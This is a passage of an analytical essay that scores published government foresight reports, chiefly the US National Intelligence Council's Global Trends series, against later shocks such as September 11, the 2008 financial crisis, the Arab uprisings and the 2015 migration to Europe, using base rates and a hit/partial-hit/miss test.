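# Did Government Horizon Scanning Anticipate the Shocks That Followed?

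## What government horizon scanning is and how a past report can be scored

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that could matter later and are not yet on the policy agenda. Many governments have small teams that read widely, interview specialists and report their findings to ministers and officials, who seldom plan past the next budget or election. Much of this work stays inside government, but since the late 1990s several governments have also published long reports about the world ten, fifteen or twenty years ahead. Enough time has passed to compare those reports with seven later shocks: the attacks of September 11, 2001, the financial crisis of 2008, the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010, the arrival of more than a million refugees and migrants in Europe in 2015, Britain's vote in 2016 to leave the European Union, the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia's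 full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

*Foresight in governments* (Dreyer and Stang, 2013) traces the practice to American officers in the Second World War, who tried to anticipate any technological, demographic or political trend that might affect the fighting. After the war, the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US government had created in the 1940s, developed it into a set of methods. The practice lost credibility when planners failed to foresee the Vietnam War, how the two sides would fight it, and then the oil shocks of the 1970s. In the 1990s, governments mostly wanted foresight about science and technology, but broad reports on the state of the world became popular again towards the end of the decade.

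### The vocabulary

Scanning is one part of foresight, the wider practice of thinking about several possible futures to improve present decisions. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) places both on a four-step cycle that European Commission advisers drew up. The steps are gathering information, making sense of it, choosing priorities and acting. Scanning belongs to the first step, and a team that only scans stops once it has handed over its findings. *Foresight*, a glossary for civil servants from the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures, describes an exercise in which the centre's staff collected more than 300 ideas. They asked whether each would take institutions by surprise, what evidence supported it and how it would affect public policy, and kept 48. A foresight project examines a single problem in more depth. The British government published one on obesity in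 2007 that looked forty years ahead and asked how the country could respond, according to the timeline in the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study for the UK government.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a given date, or an estimate of how likely it is. In 2003, Goldman Sachs forecast that by 2050 the economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China would together be larger than those of the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Italy. Readers can check that in 2050. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. As apartheid was ending, a cross-party group of South Africans wrote several, known as the Mont Fleur scenarios. One, the "flight of the flamingo", described a decade of sustainable policy leading to inclusive growth and democracy.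 The group published it in newspapers because they hoped to bring it about, so it would make little sense to treat it as a failed forecast if the decade had gone differently.

A risk register is a government's list of possible emergencies, each rated for likelihood and impact. Britain's has 95 entries. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen ("disease X") as catastrophic in impact and puts its likelihood at 5 to 25 percent over the next five years. Officials assess the likelihood of malicious acts, such as cyber attacks, over two years because these threats change faster.

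An early warning is an alert, days to months ahead, that a particular event is becoming likely. Washington's public statements in early 2022 that Russia could attack Ukraine at any moment were early warnings. Credit for them belongs to the intelligence officers who were watching the troops, not to anyone who had written about Russia years before. Usage varies, and the founders of Singapore's scanning programme described its purpose as early warning of surprises two to five years off, which counts as scanning in this report.

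These reports often use "black swan" to mean a single event that is thought unlikely or unpredictable and would cause great disruption. The Singapore glossary gives September 11 as a common example. The label needs care because it excuses a report for leaving out an event by implying that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Four bodies of work

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* is the best known of the four. The council does medium-term and long-term analysis for US intelligence, and it published an edition every four years from 1997 to 2021 for each administration to use in its early months. The early editions looked about fifteen years ahead. The seventh and last looks two decades ahead, to 2040. It starts with population, environment, economics and technology, where the council thought the data allowed reasonably confident projections, moves on to societies, states and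 the international system, where the council was less sure, and closes with five scenarios. The council consulted academics, high-school students in Washington, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America. The report gives the council's own view, not the agreed position of the US intelligence agencies. There was no 2025 edition. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the end of the Strategic Futures Group, the team behind the series, in a round of staff cuts (Axios, *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, 2025).

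The EU institutions jointly assess long-term global trends through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) to support their policy planning. Before ESPAS, EU foresight focused mainly on science and technology, with a team in the Commission's research directorate, a technology assessment panel in the European Parliament and an institute in Seville. Dreyer and Stang still described ESPAS as a recent initiative in 2013. It therefore cannot be scored on September 11 or the 2008 crisis, and its first serious tests were the migration of 2015 and the referendum of 2016.

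Britain's horizon scanning has two strands, a series of foresight units with an interrupted history and a public risk register. The government announced a national Foresight programme in 1993 and added a Horizon Scanning Centre in 2005. The Ministry of Defence began its own series, *Global Strategic Trends*, in 2001 on the American model. By 2010 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, had one person left doing horizon scanning. In 2013 a review by Sir Jon Day recommended that the country's most senior civil servant take charge of the subject. British officials still use the review's definition of scanning, which extends the search "beyond the Parliamentary term". The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes the present team. The Cabinet Office first issued the risk register in 2008 as the public version of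 a classified assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026.

Singapore's defence ministry experimented with scenario planning in the late 1980s, and in 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*. The Asian financial crisis followed in 1997, the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the respiratory disease SARS in 2003. Tan and Hoo (2008), in *Thinking about the Future*, a volume from inside the programme, give the official verdict that scenario planning "could not help us anticipate strategic shocks like 9/11 and SARS." The government responded with Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS), which combines a network of agencies with software for sharing sources, building models and looking for odd patterns in the news. The first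 version of the software was ready in October 2007, and the government added a think tank, the Centre for Strategic Futures, in 2009. Singapore is the hardest of the four to judge, because RAHS analysts work together on a classified network and the public record consists largely of books about method, glossaries and annual reviews.

### Why a past report is hard to score

Foresight writers usually say they should not be judged as forecasters. The council wrote in 2021 that its goal was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040", and that its scenarios were not predictions. RAHS's makers wrote that it "cannot foretell discrete events". The UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, attaches a similar disclaimer to its worst-case scenarios.

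The argument for these disclaimers is reasonable, since a scenario that never happens may still have been useful if the officials who worked through it reacted faster to some other surprise. *Foresight 2014* (2014), from Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, makes this point about the centre's own error. Within a few years of an assessment of energy security, shale gas had shifted discussion to cheap energy. The centre concluded that governments should work on how they prepare for several futures, rather than on improving their near-term and medium-term assessments.

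That argument is a better defence of the scenarios than of the reports around them. The council also wrote that one of its main difficulties was choosing which issues to emphasise and which to leave out. That choice depends on a view of what is likely and what would matter, even if nobody states a probability, and a minister with little time will prepare for what the report emphasises. Governments have sometimes treated the work as forecasting. In its *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 reorganisation, ODNI, the office of the US intelligence director, described the Strategic Futures Group as originally intended to be the council's "strategic and long-range forecasting arm". It is therefore fair to ask whether a reader who took a report seriously would have been better prepared for what happened.

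Vague wording also makes past reports hard to score. An invented but typical sentence, "Instability in the Middle East could increase, with consequences for Europe," would have fitted 2003, 2011, 2015 and 2023. No event could have proved it false, since "could" also covers the years in which nothing happened. Numerical ratings are hard to score too. A pandemic rating of 5 to 25 percent is consistent with both a pandemic and five years without one, so an outsider can judge such ratings only by taking many of them together. Estimates of scale in a risk register depend on their assumptions. An earlier Cabinet Office entry for a pandemic gave a figure of up to 840,000 deaths, assuming that nobody changed their behaviour and that no government measure slowed the disease. British planners call this a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of an emergency that is still plausible, so a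 real pandemic that killed fewer people would not show the entry to be wrong.

Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out whichever passage happens to fit. The Singapore glossary calls the underlying effect "retrospective coherence", meaning that a situation always makes sense afterwards. Its example is the official American inquiry into September 11, which found several occasions when the government could have acted on information it already held, although the significance of that information became clear only after the attacks. Even people who know about the effect fall for it. Peter Ho, the civil servant who did most to create RAHS, recalled in a 2007 speech that the inventor of a program that helped Las Vegas casinos spot card cheats had convinced him it would have identified all but one of the hijackers if security agencies had been running it. That may be true, but anyone who makes the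 claim already knows which nineteen names to look for. An analyst in August 2001 would have faced every other odd pattern in the same databases, with no way of telling which mattered.

Hindsight can also lead to unfairly harsh judgments. The shale gas episode makes Singapore's analysts look careless, although it surprised most of the energy world too.

### The test

Five questions deal with most of these problems. Each has to be answered from words in print before the event.

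| Question | What counts |
|---|---|
| Did the report name the event? | The kind of event, stated plainly enough that an official could have planned for it |
| Did it get the path right? | Roughly where and how the event would begin, and how it would spread |
| Did it get the timing and scale right? | Inside the period the report covers, and of the right order of size |
| How much weight did it give? | A headline finding or a scenario of its own, against one item in a list; a probability, where there is one |
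| Did anyone act? | Plans, money or exercises that documents connect to the warning |

The first four questions determine the score. A report scores a hit if it named the event, got its path roughly right and gave it weight. It scores a partial hit if it named the event but got the path, scale or weight wrong, and a miss if it did not name the event. A twenty-year report should not lose marks for failing to give the year. Timing counts as an error of path only if the report placed the event well outside its real period.

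Deciding whether a report named an event needs a stricter rule, because almost any event fits under a broad enough heading. Terrorist attacks occur every year, so "terrorism" alone is too general to count, but an official could have prepared for "an attack by a foreign terrorist group that kills thousands in an American city". Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, and the only protection against a convenient judgement is to read the passage itself and the rest of the page it appears on.

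The fifth question, whether anyone used a warning, differs from the others because it concerns the report's readers, and a good report can go to people who ignore it. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, commissioned a secret study of where Britain would stand by 1970 under its existing policies. The study forecast that Britain would be dwarfed by the superpowers, fall behind the six members of the European Economic Community and struggle to pay for both welfare and defence. The School of International Futures reckons that the study got everything right except Northern Ireland, where it failed to predict the return of violence. By that account it scores a hit on Britain's relative decline and a miss on the Troubles. It was hardly used, because Macmillan found it gloomy and withdrew it from discussion by the full Cabinet.

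Use is also the easiest of the five to overstate. The School of International Futures looked for evidence that foresight changes policy and found that officials value the work, but that a direct causal link between a piece of foresight and a specific decision is much harder to show. It cites Singapore, which recovered from the 2008 crisis faster than other countries, as a sign of what foresight can achieve. This is weak evidence because it is only one country, and Singapore also entered the crisis with large reserves and a capable civil service, so it might have recovered quickly without foresight. Where no document connects a warning to an action, it is safer to record use as "not known".

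### What naming a danger is worth

Some events are common enough that a report deserves little credit for naming them. Scoring starts with the base rate, which is how often events of a kind have happened in the past. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so a reasonable estimate is four per century, or an average of 0.6 every fifteen years. If pandemics arrive independently of one another, the chance of none in fifteen years is e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 45 percent.

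Anyone who wrote "there may be a pandemic" in a fifteen-year report thus had nearly an even chance of looking prescient, even with no knowledge of virology. The chance is 55 percent over twenty years and 18 percent over five. The five-year figure falls within the British register's band of 5 to 25 percent, so the register was apparently close to the base rate, which is sensible for planning but shows no special insight. Credit beyond the base rate has to come from details, such as the type of virus, how it would spread and which services would fail first. Forecasts of unprecedented events deserve more credit because they run a real risk of being wrong. A writer who named a British departure from the European Union before 2016 took that risk, since no member state had ever left.

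A long list also makes it more likely that a report will get something right by chance. Suppose a report names eight dangers, each with a 20 percent chance of happening in the period and none affecting the others. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. So the chance that at least one happens is about 83 percent, and the chance that two or more happen is about even. A few years later, somebody can point to a danger that came true and call it foresight, though a list like this would usually include at least one. With 95 independent entries at 3 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs would be about 94 percent.

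Assuming that the dangers are independent slightly overstates the chance that at least one will occur. Dangers often come in clusters, as when a financial crash brings down a government, and clustering makes "at least one" less likely. If all eight dangers came together or not at all, the chance would drop back to 20 percent. Real lists fall somewhere between these two cases. A risk register still has good reason to list many dangers, because its purpose is to help hospitals, councils and power companies prepare. But the length of the list affects how much credit one entry deserves. The word "pandemic", as one item among eight, earns a partial hit at most, because the list doesn't describe how a pandemic would unfold or give it more weight than the other seven dangers.

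When a forecaster states a probability, the Brier score is a more exact method. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, with an event counted as one and a non-event as zero. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70 percent to an event that then happened scores 0.09 on it. The method needs a probability and a deadline, and broad reports such as *Global Trends* seldom supply both. But the former National Intelligence Council forecasters who write the Stimson Center's annual *Top 10 Global Risks*, now in its ninth edition, assign a probability to every risk on the list.

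## September 11, the financial crisis and the Arab uprisings: the reports of 1997 to 2012

The first four editions of *Global Trends* looked ahead to 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. All four years have passed, so readers can check the council's general claims and its record on three shocks within those periods.

### The claims of 1997 and 2000

*Global Trends 2010* (1997) grew out of conferences that the council held with a Pentagon research institute in autumn 1996. It is the boldest of the four reports. The council described the developments it thought most likely, usually with the word "will", and did not list alternative scenarios. The council explained that it was not trying to "forecast" surprises, because sharp breaks with the past are rare.

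Its clearest error concerns North Korea. The council expected the next fifteen years to "witness the transformation of North Korea and resulting elimination of military tensions". The country was then in a famine, and many outsiders thought its government would fall. It survived and tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. In 2010, the year the edition describes, North Korea shelled a South Korean island, and an international inquiry concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk a South Korean warship.

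The council did better on Iraq, where it wrote that by 2010 "Saddam Husayn will be gone". The United States invaded in 2003 and overthrew him, but the council's passage included neither the invasion nor the occupation. A commentary in Common Dreams (2008), an American news site, made fun of the picture of a 2010 with Saddam gone and no American troops in Iraq. Tens of thousands of American troops were still there in 2010. The council also expected Iraq to pursue a nuclear programme, but inspectors later found that the programme had ended in 1991. On the test used here, the forecast is a partial hit because the council was right that Saddam would be gone but wrong about how it would happen.

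Some less prominent forecasts were correct. The council expected Mexico's ruling party to lose its dominance, and the party lost the presidency in 2000 after holding it for seven decades. The council also thought Indonesia was likely to have the hardest change of leader in Southeast Asia, and President Suharto resigned in 1998 amid riots.

The council missed the financial crisis that brought down Suharto, even while it was happening. It reissued the edition in November 1997 with a note that its judgments "still stand" and that the year's events supported them. Thailand's currency had collapsed in July, and by November the panic had spread to Indonesia and South Korea, yet the council still forecast sustained growth across East Asia. To its credit, it admitted near the front of *Global Trends 2015* (2000) that the earlier edition "did not foresee the global financial crisis of 1997-98".

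The 2000 edition separated projections about population and natural resources, in which the council had "fairly high confidence", from more speculative judgments about economies, governments and wars. That confidence was justified for the world's population, which the council projected at 7.2 billion in 2015 and which reached about 7.3 billion. The council was less accurate about individual countries. It projected that AIDS would reduce South Africa's population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million, but by 2015 the country had about 55 million people, in part because drug treatment had reached millions of patients. It said Russia's population might fall from 146 million to as low as 130 to 135 million, but the 2015 figure was about 144 million. In both cases the council had assumed that the bad trends of the 1990s would continue.

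Its view of Russian power had the same fault. The council wrote that Russia would be unable "to project significant military power with conventional means". Russian troops seized Crimea in 2014, and Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria in September 2015, with three months of the period left. Other judgments about the region have proved accurate. The council described a drift towards authoritarian rule under Vladimir Putin, then in his first year as president, and thought that Ukrainians of all political views would choose independence over a return to Russia's sphere of influence.

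### The claims of 2004 and 2008

For *Mapping the Global Future* (2004) the council held six regional conferences on four continents. The edition opens with a table that pairs "relative certainties" with "key uncertainties", and its four scenarios are short fictions. The council wrote that China's output, measured in dollars, might be the second largest in the world by 2020. China passed Japan to take second place in 2010, ten years before that date. The council also expected the EU to displace NATO as Europe's main institution. In 2020 European governments still relied on NATO for their defence, and Russia's seizure of Crimea had given the alliance a new purpose.

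The council was more accurate on terrorism. It expected that by 2020 similar but more scattered extremist groups would have superseded al-Qaeda, the network behind the September 11 attacks. Islamic State had overshadowed al-Qaeda by 2014, when it declared a caliphate, a state under a single Muslim ruler. In one of the council's four scenarios, "A New Caliphate", a caliph wins followers across the world but never rules a territory. Islamic State, by contrast, governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria, but most Muslims rejected it. The scenario cannot count as a forecast because the council offered it as fiction, but an official who had read it would have been better prepared in 2014.

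*Global Trends 2025* (2008) came out in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Its summary, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2008) reprinted, projected that "unprecedented economic growth" and 1.5 billion more people would strain supplies of energy, food and water. The population figure was about right, but the forecast period began with the worst recession since the Second World War. Within four years, the council wrote that the United States could become self-sufficient in energy.

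In the chairman's introduction to the same edition, the council predicted that the international system built after 1945 "will be revolutionized". Whether that came true depends on what counts as a revolution, which the council did not define. China and India have far more influence than they had in 2008, and leaders of the twenty largest economies now meet every year. But the UN Security Council has the same five permanent members, and the dollar is still the main reserve currency.

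### September 11

The 1997 edition did not anticipate the September 11 attacks. It mentioned terrorism as one of the cheap weapons that hostile states might use against a stronger America, but it concluded that no state, ideology or movement with worldwide reach would emerge by 2010 to threaten American interests. Al-Qaeda, a movement with members in dozens of countries, had already declared war on the United States in 1996.

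The council came much closer in December 2000, nine months before the attacks. In passages later collected in the CIA's *"Global Trends 2015" Terrorism-Related Excerpts*, it wrote that terrorist tactics would become more sophisticated and "designed to achieve mass casualties". It described a shift from state-sponsored groups to loose international networks, and named the Middle East and Southwest Asia as the most likely source of threats to the United States. Elsewhere in the edition it called Afghanistan "a haven for Islamic radicals and terrorist groups". It also expected enemies to avoid the American military and attack weak points, and thought this would become the main kind of threat to the American homeland.

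That describes al-Qaeda well, but the council expected a different kind of attack. It thought terrorists would go on hitting military and diplomatic buildings abroad, then turn increasingly to American companies and citizens. Al-Qaeda had already made similar attacks, bombing two embassies in Africa in 1998 and the destroyer USS *Cole* two months before the edition appeared. Within the United States, the council worried about missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and computer attacks. The paragraph headed "Terrorism" has five sentences, while the discussion of missiles and weapons of mass destruction that follows it runs to more than a page. There the council warned of long-range missiles from North Korea, probably Iran and possibly Iraq by 2015. North Korea tested one in 2006, but it failed less than a minute into its flight. Iran and Iraq had tested none by 2015.

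The edition scores a partial hit. An official who took it seriously would have worried about the right people, but would probably have spent money on missile defence, germ detection and embassy walls. Its passages on terrorism do not suggest that attackers might hijack airliners or kill thousands by a simple method.

The CIA's selection, which it posted under the heading "CIA & The War on Terrorism", also shows how choosing excerpts in hindsight can make a record look better. Its passage on threats to American infrastructure stops after a sentence on conventional munitions, information operations and weapons of mass destruction. In the full text the council went on: "Over time, such attacks increasingly are likely to be delivered by computer networks". The nineteen hijackers used knives and aeroplanes, so leaving out that sentence flatters the council, though whoever made the cut may simply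 have wanted to save space.

### The financial crisis of 2008

In 2004 the council listed a "substantially larger" world economy among its relative certainties. It projected that the economy would be about 80 percent bigger in 2020 than in 2000, and average income per person about 50 percent higher. It expected "periodic financial or other crises" but wrote that the growth had "powerful momentum behind it".

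The forecast of 80 percent growth over twenty years was not far off. World output in 2020 was roughly 70 percent above its 2000 level at market exchange rates, even though 2020 was a year of deep recession. But a crash barely changes a twenty-year total. Growth of 80 percent over twenty years is about 3 percent a year, and in 2009 the world economy shrank by a little over 1 percent. One such year among nineteen years of 3 percent growth lowers the total only from 80 percent to about 72. So the council could be nearly right about 2020 and still give a finance minister no help with 2008, when banks on both sides of the Atlantic needed rescuing within weeks.

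The 2004 edition does warn about finance, and "managing or containing financial crises" appears among the uncertainties in the table. The discussion behind it concerns developing countries, where sudden withdrawals of foreign money had hurt Mexico in the mid-1990s and much of Asia a few years later. The council thought that China and India might suffer similar crises, on a scale that the world's financial institutions might not be ready for. It wrote that the American economy would become more "vulnerable to fluctuations in the fortunes of others". The 2008 crisis instead began in the United States. American mortgage losses brought down American and European banks, and the rest of the world suffered, while China kept growing with the help of a huge government spending programme. A separate box on what could derail globalisation covers war, disease, terrorism and a popular backlash, but not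 a banking collapse.

This counts as a miss, though a more generous marker might credit the council for mentioning "financial crises". Some sort of financial crisis happens every few years, and the council described the kind that had just happened.

The older edition did better, and counts as a partial hit. In 2000 the council named five things that could slow growth, and the first was a sustained American downturn. It argued that the large trade deficit and low savings left the United States open to a loss of foreign confidence. If that happened, it warned, trading partners would suffer and financial markets "might face profound instability". The council had the right country and roughly the right way for the damage to spread, but the wrong trigger. Foreign investors did not lose confidence in the United States in 2008, and in the worst weeks they rushed to buy American government bonds.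 The council also gave the possibility little weight, because its main projection was a return to the growth rates of the 1960s, in an economy whose capacity to correct itself "will remain strong".

### The Arab uprisings

On 17 December 2010 a street vendor in Tunisia set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests drove out Tunisia's president within a month and Egypt's within two. Uprisings followed in Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria, and the Syrian one became a civil war.

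All the editions described the background to the uprisings correctly. In 1997 the council expected growing numbers of young unemployed men to increase political tension throughout the region. In 2000 it also expected populations to become larger, poorer, more urban and "more disillusioned", and governments to be too afraid of losing power to reform. It thought that information technology would destabilise the region even if only a small elite could afford the internet. It listed "the sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" among the events that could change this outlook. It also said that Islamists could come to power in countries that were starting to open up, which happened in Tunisia in 2011 and in Egypt in 2012.

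In a box near the end headed "Significant Discontinuities", the council raised the possibility of "serious, violent political upheavals in Egypt, Jordan, and Saudi Arabia". These would result from a severe fall in living standards and a failure to reach even a cold peace between Israel and the Palestinians. Egypt's uprising came in 2011, within the period the report covered. Living standards contributed to it, but Egypt's economy had been growing at about 5 percent a year, and the protesters were angry mainly with their own police and rulers. The kings of Jordan and Saudi Arabia kept their thrones. The council's list of regions where internal conflict would be most frequent included sub-Saharan Africa and the Andes but not the Middle East. The council wrote of mass demonstrations bringing down authoritarian governments only in its discussion of East Asia.

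The 2000 edition therefore partly anticipated the uprisings, and its successor did so less well. In 2004 the council wrote that governments which had coped with the challenges of the 1990s "could be overwhelmed by those of 2020", and the report's opening table lists the overthrow of regimes as a key uncertainty. But the table refers to an "arc of instability" across the Middle East, Asia and Africa, which is a large part of the world. In the Middle East, the council imagined that regimes might fall to radical Islamists or that democracy might spread from a successful Iraq, and by 2011 few Arabs saw Iraq as a model.

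The 2008 edition was the council's latest when the uprisings began, so it ought to have been the best guide. Its summary projected more conflict, partly because of "political turbulence in parts of the greater Middle East". The council also projected that fewer countries in the arc of instability would have very young populations by 2025, although the populations of several would keep growing fast. It named Afghanistan, Nigeria, Pakistan and Yemen as countries with young populations that would stay unstable unless jobs became easier to find. Of these, only Yemen had an uprising, and Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria were not among the examples. Turbulence in parts of the Middle East would have been a safe prediction for almost any fifteen years since 1945, so the edition's headline findings count as a miss.

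| Edition | September 11 | Financial crisis of 2008 | Arab uprisings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 (to 2010) | Miss | Miss | Not scored, as they began two weeks before the period ended |
| 2000 (to 2015) | Partial hit | Partial hit | Partial hit |
| 2004 (to 2020) | Published later | Miss | Partial hit, weak |
| 2008 (to 2025) | Published later | Published later | Miss, on its headline findings |

Surprisingly, the 2000 edition comes out best, although the council consulted more widely for the later ones. This is partly because it listed so many possibilities. Besides the main projections, the council printed five brakes on growth, eight discontinuities and eight uncertainties that it described as too close to call. The box that included upheavals in Egypt also listed an alliance of China, India and Russia, the collapse of the alliance between the United States and Europe, and an Asian rival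 to the International Monetary Fund, none of which had happened by 2015.

It is not known whether anyone acted on the passages. The council reported that the 1997 edition had been the centrepiece of many briefings and conferences, so officials heard about it, but there is no record of a plan or budget that resulted.

### The council's review and its critics

Before starting the fifth edition of *Global Trends*, the council commissioned academics to study the first four, then held a conference on the findings. It published a summary at the front of the new edition, *Global Trends 2030* (2012), and on the project's blog as *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers concluded that the council "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors: China up, Russia down". They also found that China's power had grown faster than each edition expected, and that the four editions together left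 a strong impression that the council underestimated rates of change.

The evidence on China bears this out, most clearly in that China became the world's second-largest economy ten years earlier than forecast. The reviewers' verdict on Russia looks generous. Russia remained far poorer than the United States, but the council had overestimated the fall in its population and, more seriously, had assumed that a smaller economy meant a harmless army. Russia had already invaded Georgia, in 2008, when the reviewers wrote.

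The reviewers also thought that the word "trends" in every title suggested continuity, and that the council needed a way to relate trends to crises. They said the council had taken American dominance for granted and paid too little attention to ideology, including the smaller shifts of belief that drive behaviour without amounting to an "ism". The point about ideology applies directly to the Arab uprisings, where the council had paid more attention to the number of unemployed young men than to what they wanted. The council paid for the study and chose which parts of it to include in the published summary. The summary describes the review as positive overall and gives no count of right and wrong claims.

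A tougher criticism came from outside in September 2012, in *Trending Upward*, a *Foreign Policy* article by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had spent two decades scoring experts' forecasts. They objected to the series' vague wording, which makes it hard for anyone to learn from the results. In the 2004 edition, for example, the council wrote that authoritarian governments "will face new pressures to democratize" but that fragile new democracies "may lack the adaptive capacity to survive". Egypt's revolution of 2011 fits the first half and its military coup of 2013 fits the second, but almost anything else that might have happened in Egypt would also have fit.

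The council's usual answer is its disclaimer about prediction, which its chairman attached to the 2008 edition and the council reprinted in 2012. It gave a fuller defence in 2004, arguing that straight-line projections fix readers' attention on a single prediction, whereas scenarios help them question their assumptions. That defence works for the caliphate story but not for the column headed "relative certainties", which lists forecasts.

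Tetlock's own research offers a better reply. He had found that experts' forecasts of political events a few years ahead were little better than chance. If so, a council that put 35 percent on something fifteen years away would be claiming a precision that nobody has. But this reply counts just as heavily against the word "certainties". It also leaves room for the council to compromise by attaching shorter-term questions with dates to its long-range claims. Suppose that in 2004 it had given odds on whether China's economy would pass Germany's by 2010. China passed Germany in 2007, so the council would have known a year before its next edition that it was underestimating how fast China was growing.

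### The 2012 edition and its black swans

The council's reviewers had asked for more on America's place in the world, and in the fifth edition it wrote a chapter on that. They had also asked for more on shocks. The council now divided its material into four "megatrends", which it considered virtually certain; six "game-changers", such as a crisis-prone world economy, whose outcome it left open; and eight black swans. It also shared drafts in close to twenty countries and ran a public blog.

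The eight black swans were:

- a severe pandemic
- much faster climate change
- the collapse of the euro or the EU
- a democratic or collapsed China
- a reformed Iran
- nuclear war, or an attack with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons
- a solar storm that damages satellites and power grids
- American withdrawal from world affairs

The council noted that all but two of the eight black swans, a democratic China and a reformed Iran, would do harm. Its reviewers had wanted it to discuss crises openly, and a minister could read this page in a minute. But the list has several faults as a set of warnings. The council gave no probabilities, so a reader could not tell whether to worry more about the pandemic or the solar storm. The entry on China covers two opposite outcomes. And some of the eight are not black swans, if that means events people think unlikely. At a rate of four influenza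 pandemics a century, the chance of at least one between 2012 and 2030 was about 51 percent, without counting pandemics caused by other viruses.

The idea was not as new as it looked. The 2000 edition had a box of discontinuities, also with eight entries, including an epidemic on the scale of AIDS and the end of the alliance between the United States and Europe. The later list was more prominent, appearing in the executive summary rather than near the back of the report, but it did not include a mass movement of refugees into Europe or a Russian war against Ukraine.

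The council seems to have taken its reviewers' advice about speed too far. After underestimating the pace of China's rise four times, it wrote that China would probably have the largest economy in the world "a few years before 2030". China's growth then slowed. In 2025 its economy was less than two thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates, though it was already larger after adjusting for China's lower prices.

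## The migration crisis of 2015

In 2015 just over a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe in small boats, nearly five times as many as the year before. About half were Syrians fleeing the civil war that had grown out of the 2011 uprising, and about a fifth were Afghans. More than 3,700 people drowned or disappeared on the way.

Two official counts measure the crisis. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, counts people who arrive by sea. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts applications for asylum, which is a state's protection from war or persecution.

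| Year | Asylum applications in the EU | Arrivals by sea |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 335,000 | 22,000 |
| 2013 | 431,000 | 59,000 |
| 2014 | 627,000 | 216,000 |
| 2015 | 1,323,000 | 1,015,000 |
| 2016 | 1,261,000 | 363,000 |

The columns differ because many asylum seekers travel by land or air and people often wait months before they can apply. Germany could not process everyone who came in the autumn of 2015, so hundreds of thousands appear in the 2016 figure. By then arrivals had fallen by almost two thirds, after the Balkan states closed their borders and Turkey agreed in March 2016 to take back people who crossed to Greece.

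Within 2015, arrivals rose every month until October, which alone brought about as many people as the whole of 2014. The approximate monthly figures, in thousands, were:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 78 | 131 | 148 | 221 | 155 | 119 |

The main route changed too. In 2014 about 170,000 people landed in Italy, mostly from Libya, and 41,000 in Greece. In 2015 about 154,000 landed in Italy and some 857,000 in Greece, most of them on islands close to the Turkish coast. Nearly all of those who reached Greece continued through Macedonia and Serbia to Hungary, or through Croatia and Slovenia after Hungary fenced its border in September. From there they went on to Austria, Germany and Sweden. To predict the route correctly, a report would have had to identify Turkey and Greece.

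### The reports of 2011 and 2012

Four years before the crisis, Britain's Government Office for Science published *Migration and Global Environmental Change* (2011), a long Foresight study of how floods, drought and rising seas would affect the movement of people to 2030 and 2060. Sir John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, commissioned the project. About 350 experts and other interested people from 30 countries took part, and the office commissioned more than 70 papers and reviews, according to the introduction to Beddington (2012), in *Changing the debate on migration and environmental change*.

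In its 2011 report *Migration and Global Environmental Change*, the Government Office for Science expected millions of people, particularly in poor countries, to be "trapped" in dangerous places. Migration costs money, and a drought or flood can use up the savings that would have paid for it. This was the report's main finding, and it went against the usual picture of climate refugees heading north. The office also warned that governments could make things worse for villagers by trying to stop them moving to cities, and it treated migration as one way for people to adapt.

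That fits what happened in Syria, although the cause there was war. At the end of 2015, about 6.6 million Syrians were displaced within the country, and about 4.6 million were registered as refugees abroad. Those who reached Greece had usually paid smugglers a thousand dollars or more for a short crossing, which the poorest could not afford. The project's subject was the environment, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving out a war.

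Syria's drought is also not a good reason to credit the UK government's study of future migration with foreseeing the crisis. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that the severe drought between 2006 and 2010 had driven as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside to the cities and helped to cause the uprising. Jan Selby and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2017, found that the drought had displaced far fewer people, and saw no good evidence that these migrants had helped to start the war. The study did cover the Mediterranean. The International Migration Institute's *Hein de Haas contributes to major UK government report on future migration* describes a background paper by the migration scholar de Haas on the region's "patterns, drivers and scenarios".

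*Global Trends 2030 – Citizens in an Interconnected and Polycentric World* (2012), the EU's first attempt at a global outlook, came out in March of that year, when the Syrian war was a year old. The EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's think tank on foreign and defence policy, wrote it for ESPAS after holding regional conferences through 2011, including one in Cairo that May.

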